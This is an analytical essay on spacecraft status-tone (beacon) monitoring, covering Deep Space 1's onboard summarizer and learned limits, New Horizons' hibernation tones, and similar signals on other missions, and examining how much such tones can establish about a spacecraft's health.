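Here z stands for other measurements and calculated values, so the limits change with the spacecraft's circumstances. For example, a battery's acceptable temperature could depend on which way the solar panels face.

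The engineers obtained L and H by training a neural network on data from the first four months of the mission, when the spacecraft was working normally. They trained it on the ground and sent the spacecraft only the finished functions, which are much simpler than the training software. Fault protection continued to use fixed limits, so an error in ELMER could affect the summaries but could not make the spacecraft shut anything down.

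ELMER did well in ground tests with recorded flight data. Over 81 days, its limits followed the slow drift of eight solar panel temperatures so closely that the conventional limits would not have fitted on the same chart. In another test, it had no rules about heaters or maneuvers, but it detected that a heater had come on unexpectedly while the solar panels were turned away from the Sun during a maneuver.

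The heater test is the better evidence because it involved a real event that the engineers had not expected. But it is only one event, and DeCoste and colleagues don't say how many false alarms ELMER raised on the same data.

Limits that follow a drift are useful only when the drift is harmless. If a panel slowly warms because its surface is deteriorating, limits calculated from its own recent temperatures will rise too and conceal the damage. Limits calculated from other measurements, such as the temperatures of neighboring panels, would not rise and so would reveal it. The report does not list the inputs to each function, so the chart alone doesn't show that ELMER would have caught a slow failure.

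In flight, ELMER monitored only ten channels, all temperatures, because the spacecraft had little memory to spare. It raised three alarms during the primary mission. Two occurred during optical navigation and were false alarms caused by the spacecraft's turns. The team had not explained the third when they wrote their report.

Three alarms are few enough for a small team to investigate, which matters in a system meant to reduce work. But ELMER had no confirmed success in flight. Two of the alarms were mistaken, and the unexplained third could have been either a real problem or another mistake.

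The engineers hoped that training the network on later data would stop the false alarms. Before retraining, they would have needed to find out what caused the unexplained alarm. If the cause was a fault and they included that data among the normal examples, the network would have learned not to flag the fault.

### Two sets of checks on one spacecraft

In the original design, fault protection triggered the tones. The redesign before launch separated the two programs. After that, any entry into standby mode was to produce the urgent tone, while the summarizer's own limits triggered the "interesting" and "important" tones.

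DeCoste and colleagues considered this a weakness, because the fault protection could examine several readings together and apply conditions, which made it much better at recognizing faults. For example, low current from a solar panel indicates a fault only if the panel is facing the Sun. The summarizer checked each channel separately against conventional limits, and the only context it had was which of the five activities was under way.

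The separation could also leave gaps in the summary. If fault protection detects a problem from a combination of readings that are each within their own limits, the summarizer opens no episode. The spacecraft may then act without engineers having a detailed record of why. Fault protection also kept the highest and lowest values of its sensors at all times, while the summarizer did so only during an episode. The team recommended that future missions use the same detection method for both and fully integrate the two programs.

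Integration would remove these gaps, but it would also remove an independent check. The engineers could confirm the one-second peaks because fault protection had recorded them separately. If both programs had used a single set of checks, the tone, the summary and the automatic response would all have missed any fault those checks did not cover. A mission could avoid this by giving the summarizer everything that fault protection detects, plus some checks of its own.

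### The goals and the published results

Before the flight, the team had set measurable goals for the experiment. These are the ones that concern the onboard software and its usefulness, with the results that DeCoste and colleagues report:

| Goal | Published result |
|---|---|
| The software selects the right tone in at least 95% of urgent cases | No test, because the team never enabled the link between standby mode and the urgent tone |
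| Summaries capture at least 90% of major events with conventional limits | No count |
| Summaries capture at least 70% of major events with ELMER's limits | No count; two false alarms and one unexplained alarm |
| Summaries are sufficient to choose a remedy at least 75% of the time | No count; the flight team did not rely on the summaries |
| Engineers can display a summary within two hours of its arrival | No times; a script collected the data each night and the team processed it the next morning |
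| Routine operations cost at least 25% less | No figure for the primary mission; a projected cut of about 62% in antenna costs |

None of these results establishes that the software met its goal, partly because major events are rare on a working spacecraft. To demonstrate a 90% capture rate with the usual statistical confidence, the software would have to capture 29 events in a row, and Deep Space 1 had far fewer events than that.

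Deep Space 1 did have a few problems, and the navigation report in the same collection as the overview by Rayman and colleagues describes two from the summer of 1999. On July 28, about 17 hours before the spacecraft was due to pass the asteroid Braille, the navigation program wrote one entry beyond the end of a list in memory. The main computer restarted and the spacecraft went into safe mode. Recovery normally took a day or two, but engineers completed it in little more than three hours. On August 23, a similar programming error put the spacecraft into safe mode again.

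The designers had intended the urgent tone for emergencies like these. Limits on temperature or voltage were unlikely to predict them, because the hardware was healthy until the software failed. With the link to standby mode enabled, the tone should have changed as soon as the spacecraft could transmit one. DeCoste and colleagues do not mention either event or say what the summaries contained afterward. Even if the software had captured both events and the star tracker failure that followed in November, three captures out of three would be compatible with a true capture rate of less than 40%.

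Simulated faults would have provided more cases. In May 1999, Remote Agent, an automated planner also tested on Deep Space 1, responded correctly to all four faults that its engineers simulated. A similar test of the urgent tone would have shown, without stopping the engine, whether a standby signal led to the right frequency. It would not have shown how the software handles faults that nobody thought to simulate.

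### Was the technology "fully validated"?

Whether the project was right to declare the technology fully validated in July 1999 depends on what it was trying to establish.

Deep Space 1 belonged to NASA's New Millennium program, which flew risky technologies so that later missions would not have to be the first to use them. Rayman and colleagues explain that even a failed technology could count as a success if engineers understood why it had failed. The project had to demonstrate only three of a group of six technologies that included the beacon, so it had little need to exaggerate the beacon's results. The experiment succeeded by the program's standards, because the software ran in space and the team found errors in units, number formats, limits and activity definitions that a later mission could avoid.

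The agreed scoring also favored this interpretation. The validation plan gave 40% of the credit to the radio link, 25% to summaries that worked as expected, 15% to summaries detailed enough for engineers to act on, 10% to tone selection and 10% to delivering the messages. For tone selection, the software only had to set a tone when a reading went out of limits. The plan gave no credit for measuring cost savings.

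The less favorable view starts from the test's measurable goals, which concerned how often the software would be right. That rate was unknown for the urgent tone, and nobody had published a count for the summaries. The timing is also hard to reconcile with a thorough test. According to Rayman and colleagues, all of the required testing except for autonomous navigation was complete by the end of June. But the limits supplied by the spacecraft's engineers had been in use only since June 15, and the beacon team had planned to study the summaries in detail from July to December.

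The declaration that the technology was "fully validated" mattered beyond this mission, because NASA required a flight demonstration before routine use on the planned Europa mission. The claim was too strong for that purpose. The trial showed that software on a spacecraft could check its channels, set a tone and build a summary, but not how many faults such a system would miss.

DeCoste and colleagues considered the flight team's interest in using the system for the extended mission the best measure of its effectiveness. That interest is some evidence in the system's favor, since the engineers knew about the false alarms. But they also faced severe cost limits, which would have made almost any way of saving antenna time attractive.

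They had little opportunity to judge the summaries in daily work. The tools for viewing them were at first available only on the beacon team's own workstation, and the later web versions could do very little. The team also built its own database, which it came to regard as a mistake. The database could not handle a simple request such as listing every episode that involved a particular channel.

### How the projected savings add up

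The flight team's plan for the extended mission had one eight-hour telemetry pass and one four-hour midweek pass each week. Over four weeks, this comes to

4 × 8 + 4 × 4 = 48 hours.

With tones, the team might have kept two of the long passes and replaced each midweek pass with a half-hour tone:

2 × 8 + 4 × 0.5 = 18 hours.

At about $608 an hour, the cost falls from $29,198 to $10,950, which saves $18,248 every four weeks, or about $237,000 a year.

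Replacing the carrier-only midweek passes saves 14 hours, or about $8,500, without reducing the information engineers receive. Dropping every other telemetry pass saves another 16 hours, or about $9,700. More than half of the projected saving therefore comes from looking at the full data less often, which is justified only if the onboard checks are reliable.

The estimate also assumes that no tone leads to an extra pass. An extra eight-hour pass costs nearly $4,900, so four in four weeks would use up the entire saving. False alarms can therefore cost money. An "interesting" tone could wait for the next scheduled pass, but a false "important" tone would sometimes require an extra one.

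Setup time makes less difference. If the antenna needs 45 minutes of setup for every pass, as the research antenna did during the tone tests, the total falls from 54 hours to 22.5, a saving of 58% instead of 62%.

These figures cover only the antenna, while the goal of a 25% reduction applied to all routine operations, including staff. The operations team had averaged about 50 full-time positions during the primary mission. DeCoste and colleagues expected "substantial" savings from having fewer people analyze routine telemetry but gave no amount. They also did not subtract the work of maintaining the limits, investigating false alarms and correcting the receiver's frequency by hand.

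### The extended mission and the lost star tracker

After the primary mission ended in September 1999, Deep Space 1 set out toward two comets with a smaller staff, and the tones remained in use. According to an appendix to the report by DeCoste and colleagues, tone passes took place "just about every week" from June 1999 to May 2000, and the summarizer stayed on continuously. Another page of the report is dated February 2000, so the entry for the last months may be a later addition or a plan. The appendix does not list the tones received.

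That omission matters because the star tracker failed that autumn, and the designers had given a failed star tracker as an example of a fault that calls for the urgent tone. The sensor, which helps determine which way the spacecraft is pointing, stopped working on November 11, according to SpaceDaily's *Successful Workaround in Deep Space* (2000). The spacecraft put itself into standby mode, as JPL reported in *Deep Space 1 Mission Status 11-17-1999* (1999).

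If the team had enabled the link to standby mode for the extended mission, the next weekly tone should have been "urgent". DeCoste and colleagues write that they never enabled it, and the February 2000 date suggests that it was still disabled in November. The failure could still have changed the tone to "interesting" or "important" if it had pushed one of the summarizer's channels past its limit. No published result establishes which tone, if any, the spacecraft sent.

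A status tone was of little use to the engineers once they knew about the failure. They needed detailed data from the spacecraft and a way to send it new software, and both required pointing its main antenna at Earth. They managed to do this in December as part of a rotation, according to SpaceRef's *Deep Space 1 Mission Status December 17, 1999* (1999). JPL (2000) reported that on January 14 the spacecraft pointed the antenna at Earth without the star tracker and sent a large volume of data.

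A tone might still have helped between those contacts. During the tests, the spacecraft had sent tones through its small antennas, which would have suited a spacecraft that could not reliably aim its main antenna. But the accounts of the rescue describe antenna pointing and new software, and there is no evidence that the engineers relied on tones.

The failure also disrupted the plan to save antenna time. The largest projected saving was based on a telemetry pass every two weeks, but in January 2000 SpaceDaily described a weekly session with the Deep Space Network. Engineers trying to rescue a spacecraft need more contact than the routine schedule provides, so estimates based on uneventful months tend to overstate the saving.

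By February the team was writing new control software, according to JPL (2000). In June the spacecraft could fully determine its orientation for the first time since the failure, according to JPL's *Mission Update* (2000). It now used its camera to follow a bright star. In September 2001 it passed the comet Borrelly and took what were then the sharpest pictures of a comet's nucleus. Rayman (2003), in *The Successful Conclusion of the Deep Space 1 Mission*, reports that the team then returned to testing the technologies from the primary mission, but his abstract does not specifically mention the tones.

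Shortly before the comet encounter, another incident showed a limit of checking channels one at a time. On September 11, 2001, the attacks in the United States stopped work at JPL, so the team could not send a planned course correction. The spacecraft also lost its guide star that day, and the direction of its engine's thrust wandered slowly across the sky. The engine was running, so temperature and power readings could have stayed within limits. A check on attitude control might have caught the lost star. Navigators could see the effect as a shift in the predicted flyby point, which they calculated from radio tracking and pictures of the comet. By coincidence, the shift had brought the spacecraft close to its intended course.

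## New Horizons and its weekly status tone in hibernation

The published results from Deep Space 1 include only three tones that onboard software selected. New Horizons provides a much longer record. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built and operates the spacecraft, which NASA launched in January 2006. It flew past Pluto in July 2015 and past Arrokoth, a small body beyond Pluto, in January 2019. It hibernated for most of the journey to Pluto, with much of its equipment off, and a status tone was its most regular contact with Earth. The first operational hibernation began on June 27, 2007. No earlier mission had used hibernation and its tones in routine operations, according to Spaceflight Now's *New Horizons slips into electronic slumber* (2007).

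### A spinning spacecraft with most equipment off

In hibernation the spacecraft spins five times a minute around the axis of its main antenna. The spin keeps that axis steady, so the antenna stays pointed near Earth without thruster firings. Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues (2007), in *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, explain that the spacecraft cannot control its own orientation in this state. It sends the tone through a medium-gain antenna, a small dish with a fairly wide beam, which works as long as Earth is within about four degrees of the spin axis.

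Stern (2017), the mission's principal investigator, writes in *No Sleeping Back on Earth!* that the radios, the main computer, and the power and temperature controls stay on during hibernation. Three instruments that measure dust and charged particles also stay on. Guidance, propulsion and all the backup units are off, which spares parts that wear out with use. Hersman, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report in *The New Horizons Spacecraft* that by 2022 the spacecraft had been in flight for nearly 150,000 hours, but its gyroscope units had run for only about 30,000 hours combined.

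The spacecraft runs a list of stored commands, each at a set time on its onboard clock. A list for normal operations covers two or three weeks, while one for hibernation can cover a year, according to the mission's operations manager, Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*. One of the stored commands ends hibernation.

This arrangement also freed staff time. Bowman's team prepared the command sequences for the Pluto flyby years in advance, largely while the spacecraft was hibernating. Because the team was small and had only one chance at Pluto, the staff time may have mattered more to the mission than the antenna time.

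### How onboard rules select the tone

New Horizons's fault protection consists of rules that the main computer evaluates continuously. The spacecraft had 126 rules at launch and about 170 by 2023. A rule can combine any telemetry measurements, and it takes effect only if its condition is true a required number of times within an interval set for that rule, so a brief spike in a noisy reading need not trigger it. When a rule takes effect, the computer runs stored commands that correct the fault, change the tone to alert the operators, or put the spacecraft into safe mode.

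Deep Space 1's summarizer lacked both features. New Horizons also follows its engineers' advice to use the same checks for the tone and for fault protection, so a fault the checks don't cover will trigger neither a response nor a red tone.

Fountain and colleagues describe a rule for propellant leaks that shows why combining measurements helps. The tank contains liquid propellant and a fixed amount of helium gas under pressure. If the pressure falls, propellant may have leaked out, or the tank may only have cooled. The software therefore calculates the volume of the gas from the ideal gas law:

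V = nRT / P,

where n is the amount of gas, R a constant, T the temperature in kelvins and P the pressure. If temperature and pressure both fall by 10%, V is unchanged and nothing has leaked. If the pressure falls by 10% at a constant temperature, V has grown by 11%, because the gas has expanded into space that propellant used to fill. The rule compares V with an earlier value, so it can distinguish a leak from cooling, which a fixed limit on pressure can't do.

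The main computer, which runs the rules, could also fail while the second computer is off during hibernation. A separate power distribution unit therefore monitors a pulse that the main computer sends every second. If the pulse is missing for 180 seconds, the unit switches on the second computer and transfers control to it. This should prevent a crash from leaving an outdated green tone in place for long.

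Stern describes seven possible tones, compared with four on Deep Space 1. One is "green", which means that all is well, and the others are "various shades of red", whose individual meanings he does not list. According to Fountain and colleagues, if the spacecraft is in safe mode and can't establish contact with Earth, it turns its antenna toward the Sun as a last resort and transmits a red tone to report a critical fault. The signal can still reach Earth because, seen from the Pluto region, Earth is always close to the Sun.

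Several red tones would be useful if each called for a different response, such as an immediate request for a large antenna or a contact within days. But the public accounts of the flight distinguish only green from red, so they don't show whether having more than one red tone ever helped the operators.

### Six red reports on the way to Pluto

Stern writes that New Horizons hibernated for about 250 weeks between 2007 and 2014 and sent only "a handful" of red tones. Bowman reports that over the whole primary mission, the team carried out 18 hibernation periods and recovered from six red beacons and four safe modes. If all six red beacons came during hibernation, the spacecraft sent one every 42 weeks on average, or in 2.4% of its weekly reports.

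Stern described one red tone in detail soon afterward, in a column in SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizons Mission* (2008). The spacecraft sent it as its weekly tone on Monday, July 7, 2008. The team contacted the spacecraft that evening and downloaded diagnostic data the next day. By midweek they knew that the main computer had become stuck in a software loop and reset itself. On Friday they judged it safe to continue and commanded the spacecraft back into hibernation. Every tone over the next three weeks was green.

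This episode supports the designers' case. The team was also collecting telemetry during hibernation, but only every other Thursday. Without the tone, they would have learned of the reset at the next telemetry contact, either three or ten days later. The tone let them learn of it at least three days sooner, and the difference would have been greater under the monthly schedule they were planning for 2009.

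The tone quickly led the operators to the data, but finding the cause took much longer. A year later the team was still studying similar resets on its ground simulator and had no explanation, according to SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizons Mission to Pluto* (2009). Hersman and colleagues later reported that some of the mission's computer resets came from a coding error, which the team has since corrected, and others from radiation. They don't say which caused the 2008 reset. Resets have occurred about once a year, roughly ten times as often as engineers predicted before launch.

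Neither Stern nor Bowman describes what the telemetry showed for the other five red tones, so it is impossible to tell how many were false alarms. Bowman's word "recovered" suggests that they required some work, but a false alarm can require work too.

Some resets also happened while the spacecraft was awake. In November 2007 the main computer restarted twice within a week, first because of a charged particle and then because of a glitch on its power line. Stern (2007) explains in *The PI's Perspective* that the team postponed hibernation until late December and planned to collect data three or four times a week in the meantime. When they had an unexplained fault, the operators wanted telemetry and were unwilling to rely on a weekly tone.

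### Problems that green tones could hide

Late in 2008, engineers noticed in the telemetry that a transmitter circuit card sometimes drew 10% to 20% too much current after they switched it on. This happened on both the main and backup transmitters, and the excess sometimes began only tens of minutes after switch-on. SpaceRef's 2009 column does not mention a red tone for this. The engineers were convinced that the extra current was harmless, but they added tests to the next checkout because it had begun after almost three years of flight and they could not explain it.

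A status tone is likely to leave out this kind of finding. An excess of 10% may well be within the limit of any rule designed to protect the hardware. The excess was interesting because it was new, and the engineers could recognize that only by comparing current data with old data. The affected card also appears to be the one that generates the status tones.

However, the excess current may have first appeared when no tones were in use, because the spacecraft was awake for a checkout from September to mid-December 2008. It is therefore not a clear case of a wrong green report. Stern's columns and the two APL papers from 2023 do not describe any case in which the team woke the spacecraft after weeks of green tones and found serious damage.

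During hibernation, the rules can't check whether equipment that is off, such as a star tracker or the backup computer, would work, because these units produce little or no data until someone switches them on. The mission therefore planned to wake the spacecraft for about 60 days each year to test its subsystems and instruments. *Overview of the New Horizons Science Payload* (2007) adds that these checkouts would keep the operators trained for Pluto. The checkouts thus also addressed Swartwout and Kitts's concern about operators getting out of practice.

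The annual checkouts were thorough. The first, in 2007, included more than 500 activities, and the third, in 2009, covered the main and backup hardware in every subsystem. During the first, a subtle error in a command script caused the spacecraft to partly lose track of its timeline. Stern was glad that this had happened in 2007 and not at Pluto. The operators caught the error while they were working the spacecraft hard, and it would have been less likely to appear during hibernation.

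### How often telemetry backed up the tones

The team gradually reduced its contact with the spacecraft during hibernation as it gained confidence, which Stern called a "lengthening of the leash". In November 2007 he expected to receive telemetry monthly from early 2008, but the reduction was slower. In April 2008 the spacecraft was still sending a brief telemetry report on most Thursdays (Stern, 2008, *New Horizon Tones Green On All Beacons As Long Cruise To Pluto*).

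| Period | Status tone | Telemetry during hibernation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Seven check-ins planned in two weeks | Not specified |
| April 2008 | Every Monday | Most Thursdays |
| June to August 2008 | Every Monday | Every other Thursday |
| December 2008 | Weekly | "Bimonthly", at 10 bits per second |
| April 2017 | Weekly | About once a month |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | Weekly | None |

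The December 2008 entry comes from SpaceRef's *NASA's New Horizons Earns a Holiday* (2008), where "bimonthly" could mean twice a month or every two months. The practice continued throughout the flight to Pluto. *New Horizons hibernation operations* (Hamilton, Hart and colleagues, 2015) lists both beacon and telemetry contacts among the activities of a hibernation period. The monthly figure for 2017 comes from NASA's *Nap time for New Horizons* (2017).

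These telemetry contacts used most of the antenna time. In August 2008 the team booked 1.5 hours for each tone and eight hours for each telemetry contact. Over four weeks, this comes to

4 × 1.5 + 2 × 8 = 22 hours,

of which the tones account for only six. Cutting telemetry to once a month brings the total down to 14 hours, and dropping it altogether leaves six. As on Deep Space 1, the largest savings come from looking at the data less often.

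The data were also sparse. At 10 bits per second, an eight-hour contact could deliver at most 36 kilobytes, about a dozen pages of plain text. That was enough to check temperatures, voltages and the computer's status, but not to track each reading from minute to minute. Still, the readings did not depend on the rules that selected the tone, so an engineer could see a temperature drifting toward its limit while every tone was green.

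The most recent hibernation seems to have had no telemetry checks. It began on August 7, 2025, and lasted 321 days, the longest of the mission. NASA (2026) reports that every weekly tone was green. It also states that operators do not send commands or retrieve data during hibernation, and that the team would begin downloading health data after the spacecraft woke up. If operators retrieved no data at all during this hibernation, they went from one telemetry check for about every four tones in 2017 to none for about 46 tones.

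NASA doesn't explain the change, but distance may be part of the reason. In June 2026 New Horizons was 9.5 billion kilometers from Earth, compared with 5.7 billion in April 2017, so the same transmitter and antenna would deliver only about a third of the power. The main antenna's stronger beam could compensate, but it is much narrower. Hersman and colleagues calculate that the spacecraft can now communicate with Earth for about 100 days a year without turning, and they propose hibernation for the other 265. The smaller antenna's wide beam covers Earth's entire yearly movement as seen from that distance, so a simple tone can get through during months when telemetry would be difficult or would require propellant. For those months, it is fairer to compare the tone with no signal than with telemetry.

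New Horizons had entered this hibernation with updated fault protection software, which the team had adapted for operation farther from the Sun, according to NASA (2025). This also made the timing less favorable, because the record from 2007 to 2014 provides little evidence of how well the revised rules work. A few telemetry contacts in the first months would have been especially useful for checking the tones that these rules selected.

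The delay after a red tone has also grown. In June 2026, a signal took 8 hours and 52 minutes to reach Earth. After receiving a red tone, operators would have to send a command and wait for the reply, so the first diagnostic data would arrive at least 17 hours and 44 minutes later. The fault could be up to a week old when the tone arrived.

The radio signal could provide independent evidence that partly makes up for missing telemetry. New Horizons carries a very stable oscillator as the reference for its transmissions, so operators could use the frequency check that was unreliable on Deep Space 1. This check could reveal a leak that pushed the spacecraft, even if the tone was green. A drop in signal strength could reveal that the spin axis had moved. The published accounts of hibernation don't mention whether the team makes these checks each week.

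### The safe mode of July 2015

Ten days before the Pluto flyby, the operators had to use live telemetry to diagnose a fault. Early on July 4, 2015, they sent the main computer the command sequence for the nine days around closest approach. After the signal's round trip, at 1:10 p.m. Eastern time, they could see that the commands were arriving, but at 1:54 p.m. they lost contact.

They first checked the antenna and the ground equipment, which were working. At 3:11 p.m. the signal returned, but from the backup computer. The spacecraft was in safe mode, spinning, with no active command sequence. *Astronomy* reported that the spacecraft then began sending telemetry to help engineers find the problem.

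Bowman explains that the main computer had been compressing stored data to free memory while also writing the new command sequence to permanent storage. It could not handle both at once, so its regular pulse stopped. The fault protection treated the missing pulse as a computer failure and switched to the backup, as designed. NASA concluded that the cause was a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands and that there had been no hardware or software fault.

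The team had a detailed recovery plan by about 10:30 that evening, less than nine hours after losing contact. By 4 p.m. the next day they knew the original computer was healthy, and they decided to return to it for the flyby. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) summarizes the July 6 briefing at which NASA explained the cause. The flyby sequence started on schedule on July 7. The mission had lost almost three days of planned activities and part of one set of observations, but none of its highest-priority science.

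A status tone would probably have been red in this situation, because the rules detected the missing pulse. But a red tone for a failed computer would have pointed the operators toward the wrong explanation, since the computer was not broken. To understand what had happened, they needed to know which tasks it had been running and to have evidence that it still worked. They were also in contact with the spacecraft at the time. With only a weekly tone, they might have learned of the problem several days later, too late to restore the spacecraft for the first planned observations of the flyby.

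This comparison has limits. The mission never intended to rely on tones so close to Pluto, and the overload happened during an operation that would not take place in hibernation. The engineers also had an obvious lead, because they had just sent commands that contributed to the overload. Telemetry makes a diagnosis possible but does not guarantee one. The engineers had telemetry after the red tone in 2008, but the cause remained unexplained for at least a year.

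### What 46 green reports can establish

The 321 days of the latest hibernation contain about 46 weekly reports, all of them green. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how often red reports could occur under the same conditions. Suppose that each report has the same probability p of being red, independently of the others. The probability that all 46 are green is then

(1 − p)⁴⁶.

If the chance p that a given report is not green were above about 6.3%, a run of 46 greens would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of reports, gives a threshold of 6.5%.

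So even a year of only green reports is compatible with an average of one red report every 16 weeks, and it doesn't show that New Horizons has become more reliable. At the earlier rate of red reports, 2.4% a week, the spacecraft would still have about a one-in-three chance of sending 46 green reports in a row. A run of 124, nearly two and a half years of hibernation, would be needed to make the old rate implausible by the same standard.

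The 6.3% limit applies to red reports, not to faults. A report is red only if a rule detects a fault or raises a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a new fault appeared in 10% of weeks and the rules could detect one fault in five. Ignoring false alarms, 2% of reports would be red, and the chance of 46 greens in a row would be 39%. Over those 46 weeks, the spacecraft would develop between four and five faults on average. An unbroken run of greens could therefore come from a healthy spacecraft or from one with several faults that its rules don't cover.

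Bowman acknowledges this limit when discussing the preparations for Pluto. The team estimated that it could recover from a new kind of fault in about four days, but only if the onboard software could detect the fault, which she describes as one "for which there was code onboard". More weeks of green tones strengthen the evidence that detectable faults are rare, but they don't widen or measure the range of faults the software can detect, and the probability of a hidden fault depends on that range.

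The spacecraft's later performance makes it unlikely that the green tones on the way to Pluto concealed lasting damage to the equipment the flyby needed. After about 250 weeks of hibernation, New Horizons passed Pluto within 45 kilometers of its intended position. In 2023 Hersman and colleagues reported that all its systems were working normally, including every thruster. If a serious fault had gone unnoticed during the cruise, it would probably have shown up by then.

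The spacecraft's condition at Pluto and its many green tones are weaker evidence that the rules are good at finding faults. A well-built spacecraft with few faults would have arrived in the same condition, and sent nearly as many green tones, even if its rules had missed most of those faults. The rules are tested only when something breaks, which has happened too rarely on New Horizons to give a detection rate. The published accounts describe only one of the six red tones in enough detail to judge it.

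The data downloaded after waking could provide a stronger test. If the stored health data cover the whole hibernation, engineers can compare them with each week's green report and look for abnormal readings that the revised rules missed. The team would still have to switch on and test the equipment that had been off since August. NASA announced that the spacecraft was in good health just before this download began, so the announcement relied on the tones and the first live telemetry.

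## Other status signals in use, in space and under water

New Horizons transmits its weekly tone whether or not anything is wrong, so its operators can treat a missing tone as a warning. Other missions used different signalling arrangements because their vehicles were short of power, faced away from Earth or had lost part of their radio. What operators can learn from a status signal depends on which side starts the exchange, how much the signal can convey, and what silence means.

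### An alarm tone for a space telescope

SIRTF, the infrared telescope that NASA launched in 2003 and renamed Spitzer, was to trail the Earth around the Sun and spend most of its time observing. Its planners intended to collect telemetry every 12 hours. They also wanted to hear about faults sooner, but a routine tone every 2 hours would have required turning the telescope toward Earth 12 times a day.

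Under the plan Sherwood and colleagues describe, a telescope would stop observing, turn its antenna toward Earth and transmit a plain carrier only if it had a problem. Operators would treat the carrier as a call for help. For a fault at a random moment, the average wait would fall from six hours to one.

This scheme also suited SIRTF's transponder, which could send a carrier but did not support the tones that Deep Space 1 used. Engineers therefore did not have to modify a spacecraft they had already designed. Operators could not tell an emergency from a problem that could wait, but this mattered little because they would respond to any call for help by contacting the telescope and collecting telemetry.

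Silence could mean either that the telescope was healthy or that it could not transmit. To raise the alarm, the telescope had to recognize the fault, interrupt its observations, turn accurately toward Earth and power its transmitter. If any of these steps had failed, no alarm would have reached Earth. The scheme would therefore have reported moderate faults more reliably than the most serious ones.

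The 12-hour telemetry passes limited this risk. If the transmitter died, the operators would find out at the next pass, no later than they would have without the alarm tone. If the mission had used the tone to justify a pass only every few days, a dead spacecraft could have gone unnoticed until the next one.

A missing tone may be harmless even when a healthy spacecraft is supposed to send one, as on Deep Space 1. Sherwood and colleagues point out that an autonomous spacecraft may be doing something more important than reporting its health to the ground. But this explanation stops being plausible after some number of days, so operators need the tone history and the time since the last tone.

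If a spacecraft has sent "nominal" for twenty weeks and then misses one tone, a scheduling error or high wind at the antenna is a plausible cause, and waiting a day may be reasonable. If the last two tones were "interesting" and "important", the same gap could mean that a growing fault has reached the transmitter. Sherwood and colleagues don't say how many days of silence are too many. Each mission has to set that limit, preferably before the first gap, when nobody is looking for a reassuring explanation.

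### Parker Solar Probe after each solar pass

Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in 2018 to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, loses radio contact with Earth for part of every orbit and can report only afterward. According to Global Science's *La sonda Parker Solar entra di nuovo nella corona solare* (2026), the positions of the Sun, the probe and Earth rule out direct contact during this period. The probe also has to keep its heat shield facing the Sun, which prevents it from pointing its low-gain antenna correctly.

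The probe made its record-setting approach on December 24, 2024, and on December 26 its operators received a status tone indicating normal operation. Six days later, they confirmed that its systems and instruments were healthy (NASA, 2025). The tone again indicated normal operation on September 18, 2025, two days after another close approach (NASA, 2025), and in December 2025 (NASA, 2025).

Around its March 2026 pass, Parker was out of contact for about a month, as planned, until its tone arrived on March 14. According to NASA, the probe was to begin sending detailed telemetry on March 17 and science data the next day. Engadget's *Parker Solar Probe makes another flyby of the sun* (2026) reports that another tone signaled that all was well after the 28th pass, which began on June 3.

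The silence is planned, so operators can infer nothing about the probe's condition from it until the tone is due. They could not have helped the probe during that month anyway. They learn from the tone whether to prepare for routine data collection or a rescue, and a few days' notice helps them find antenna time and call in specialists.

After the first solar approach in November 2018, NASA explained that the probe had sent the best of four possible status signals, which meant that it was operating well and had resolved any minor problems by itself. The probe would therefore have sent the same signal whether it had no faults or several that its software had corrected. Operators deciding whether to intervene can treat these cases the same way, but engineers who want to know whether a part is wearing out need to distinguish them.

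Global Science reports that engineers use Parker's telemetry to compare the temperatures behind the heat shield from one pass to the next. These temperatures would slowly rise if the shield were cracking or losing its effectiveness, but they have stayed essentially the same for almost eight years. A tone based on alarm limits could keep indicating good status during such a rise until a reading crossed a limit.

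Operators can also use the telemetry to check each Parker tone within days. Parker's tones are therefore better supported than the green tones from New Horizons's latest hibernation, when operators apparently collected no telemetry for 321 days. However, all the recent passes went well, so these checks don't show whether the tones would correctly report a problem.

### Coded tones during landings and engine burns

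Operators can't help a spacecraft while it lands on Mars, because the descent takes about six or seven minutes and a radio signal can take more than twenty minutes to reach Earth. By the time they learn that the spacecraft has entered the atmosphere, it has either landed or crashed. Signals sent during the descent are mainly useful afterward, when they help investigators find out how far a failed landing got. NASA learned their value in 1999, when Mars Polar Lander disappeared without sending any signal during its descent.

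The rovers Spirit and Opportunity sent coded tones directly to Earth as they landed on Mars in January 2004. Ordinary telemetry would have been hard to receive because each spacecraft slowed abruptly, which changed the received frequency, and swung under its parachute while transmitting through small antennas. A conventional receiver could easily have lost track of the signal's phase, whereas a tone detector only has to find which frequency is present, as with Deep Space 1.

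Deep Space 1 chose among four frequencies, whereas the rovers could use 256. Each tone lasted about ten seconds and conveyed

log₂ 256 = 8 bits,

a rate of 0.8 bits per second. A six-minute descent left time for about 36 tones, or 288 bits in all, the equivalent of 36 letters of plain text. That was enough to report such events as the opening of the parachute and the release of the heat shield.

Many of these tones indicated a completed step rather than the vehicle's overall health, which makes them more useful to an investigator. If the last tone indicates that the parachute opened, the investigator can focus on the steps after it. A single tone for "descent normal" would leave every step suspect. But the tones still depend on the vehicle's own sensors and software, which can wrongly indicate that a step happened as planned.

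Silence was hard to interpret in these minutes too. After Spirit hit the ground inside its airbags, its signal disappeared for about 15 minutes. The lander could have been destroyed, or its antenna could have come to rest in an unfavorable position. The team had known such a gap was possible, so they kept listening.

Juno, NASA's Jupiter orbiter, used similar tones in July 2016 while it fired its main engine for 35 minutes to enter orbit. It had to point the engine in the right direction, which left its main antenna facing away from Earth. The tones reported the progress of the burn through another antenna, but the operators did not have to rely on them alone. The burn changed the spacecraft's speed by 542 meters per second. If that change had been entirely along the line to Earth, it would have shifted a carrier at 8.4 GHz by

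8.4 × 10⁹ × 542 / (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 15,000 Hz.

The actual shift depended on the angle, which navigators knew. They could compare the received frequency with their prediction to see whether the engine was slowing the spacecraft as planned. This evidence was independent of Juno's own assessment, because a weak engine would have produced too small a shift even if the tones had indicated a normal burn.

### Rosetta's 31 months without a signal

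Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet mission, sent no status signal for most of its coldest period. It ran on solar power, and its orbit took it too far from the Sun to keep all its equipment running. In June 2011 the operators set it spinning slowly with its solar panels toward the Sun. They then waited 957 days with the transmitter off and the main computer, some heaters and the clocks that would end hibernation still on.

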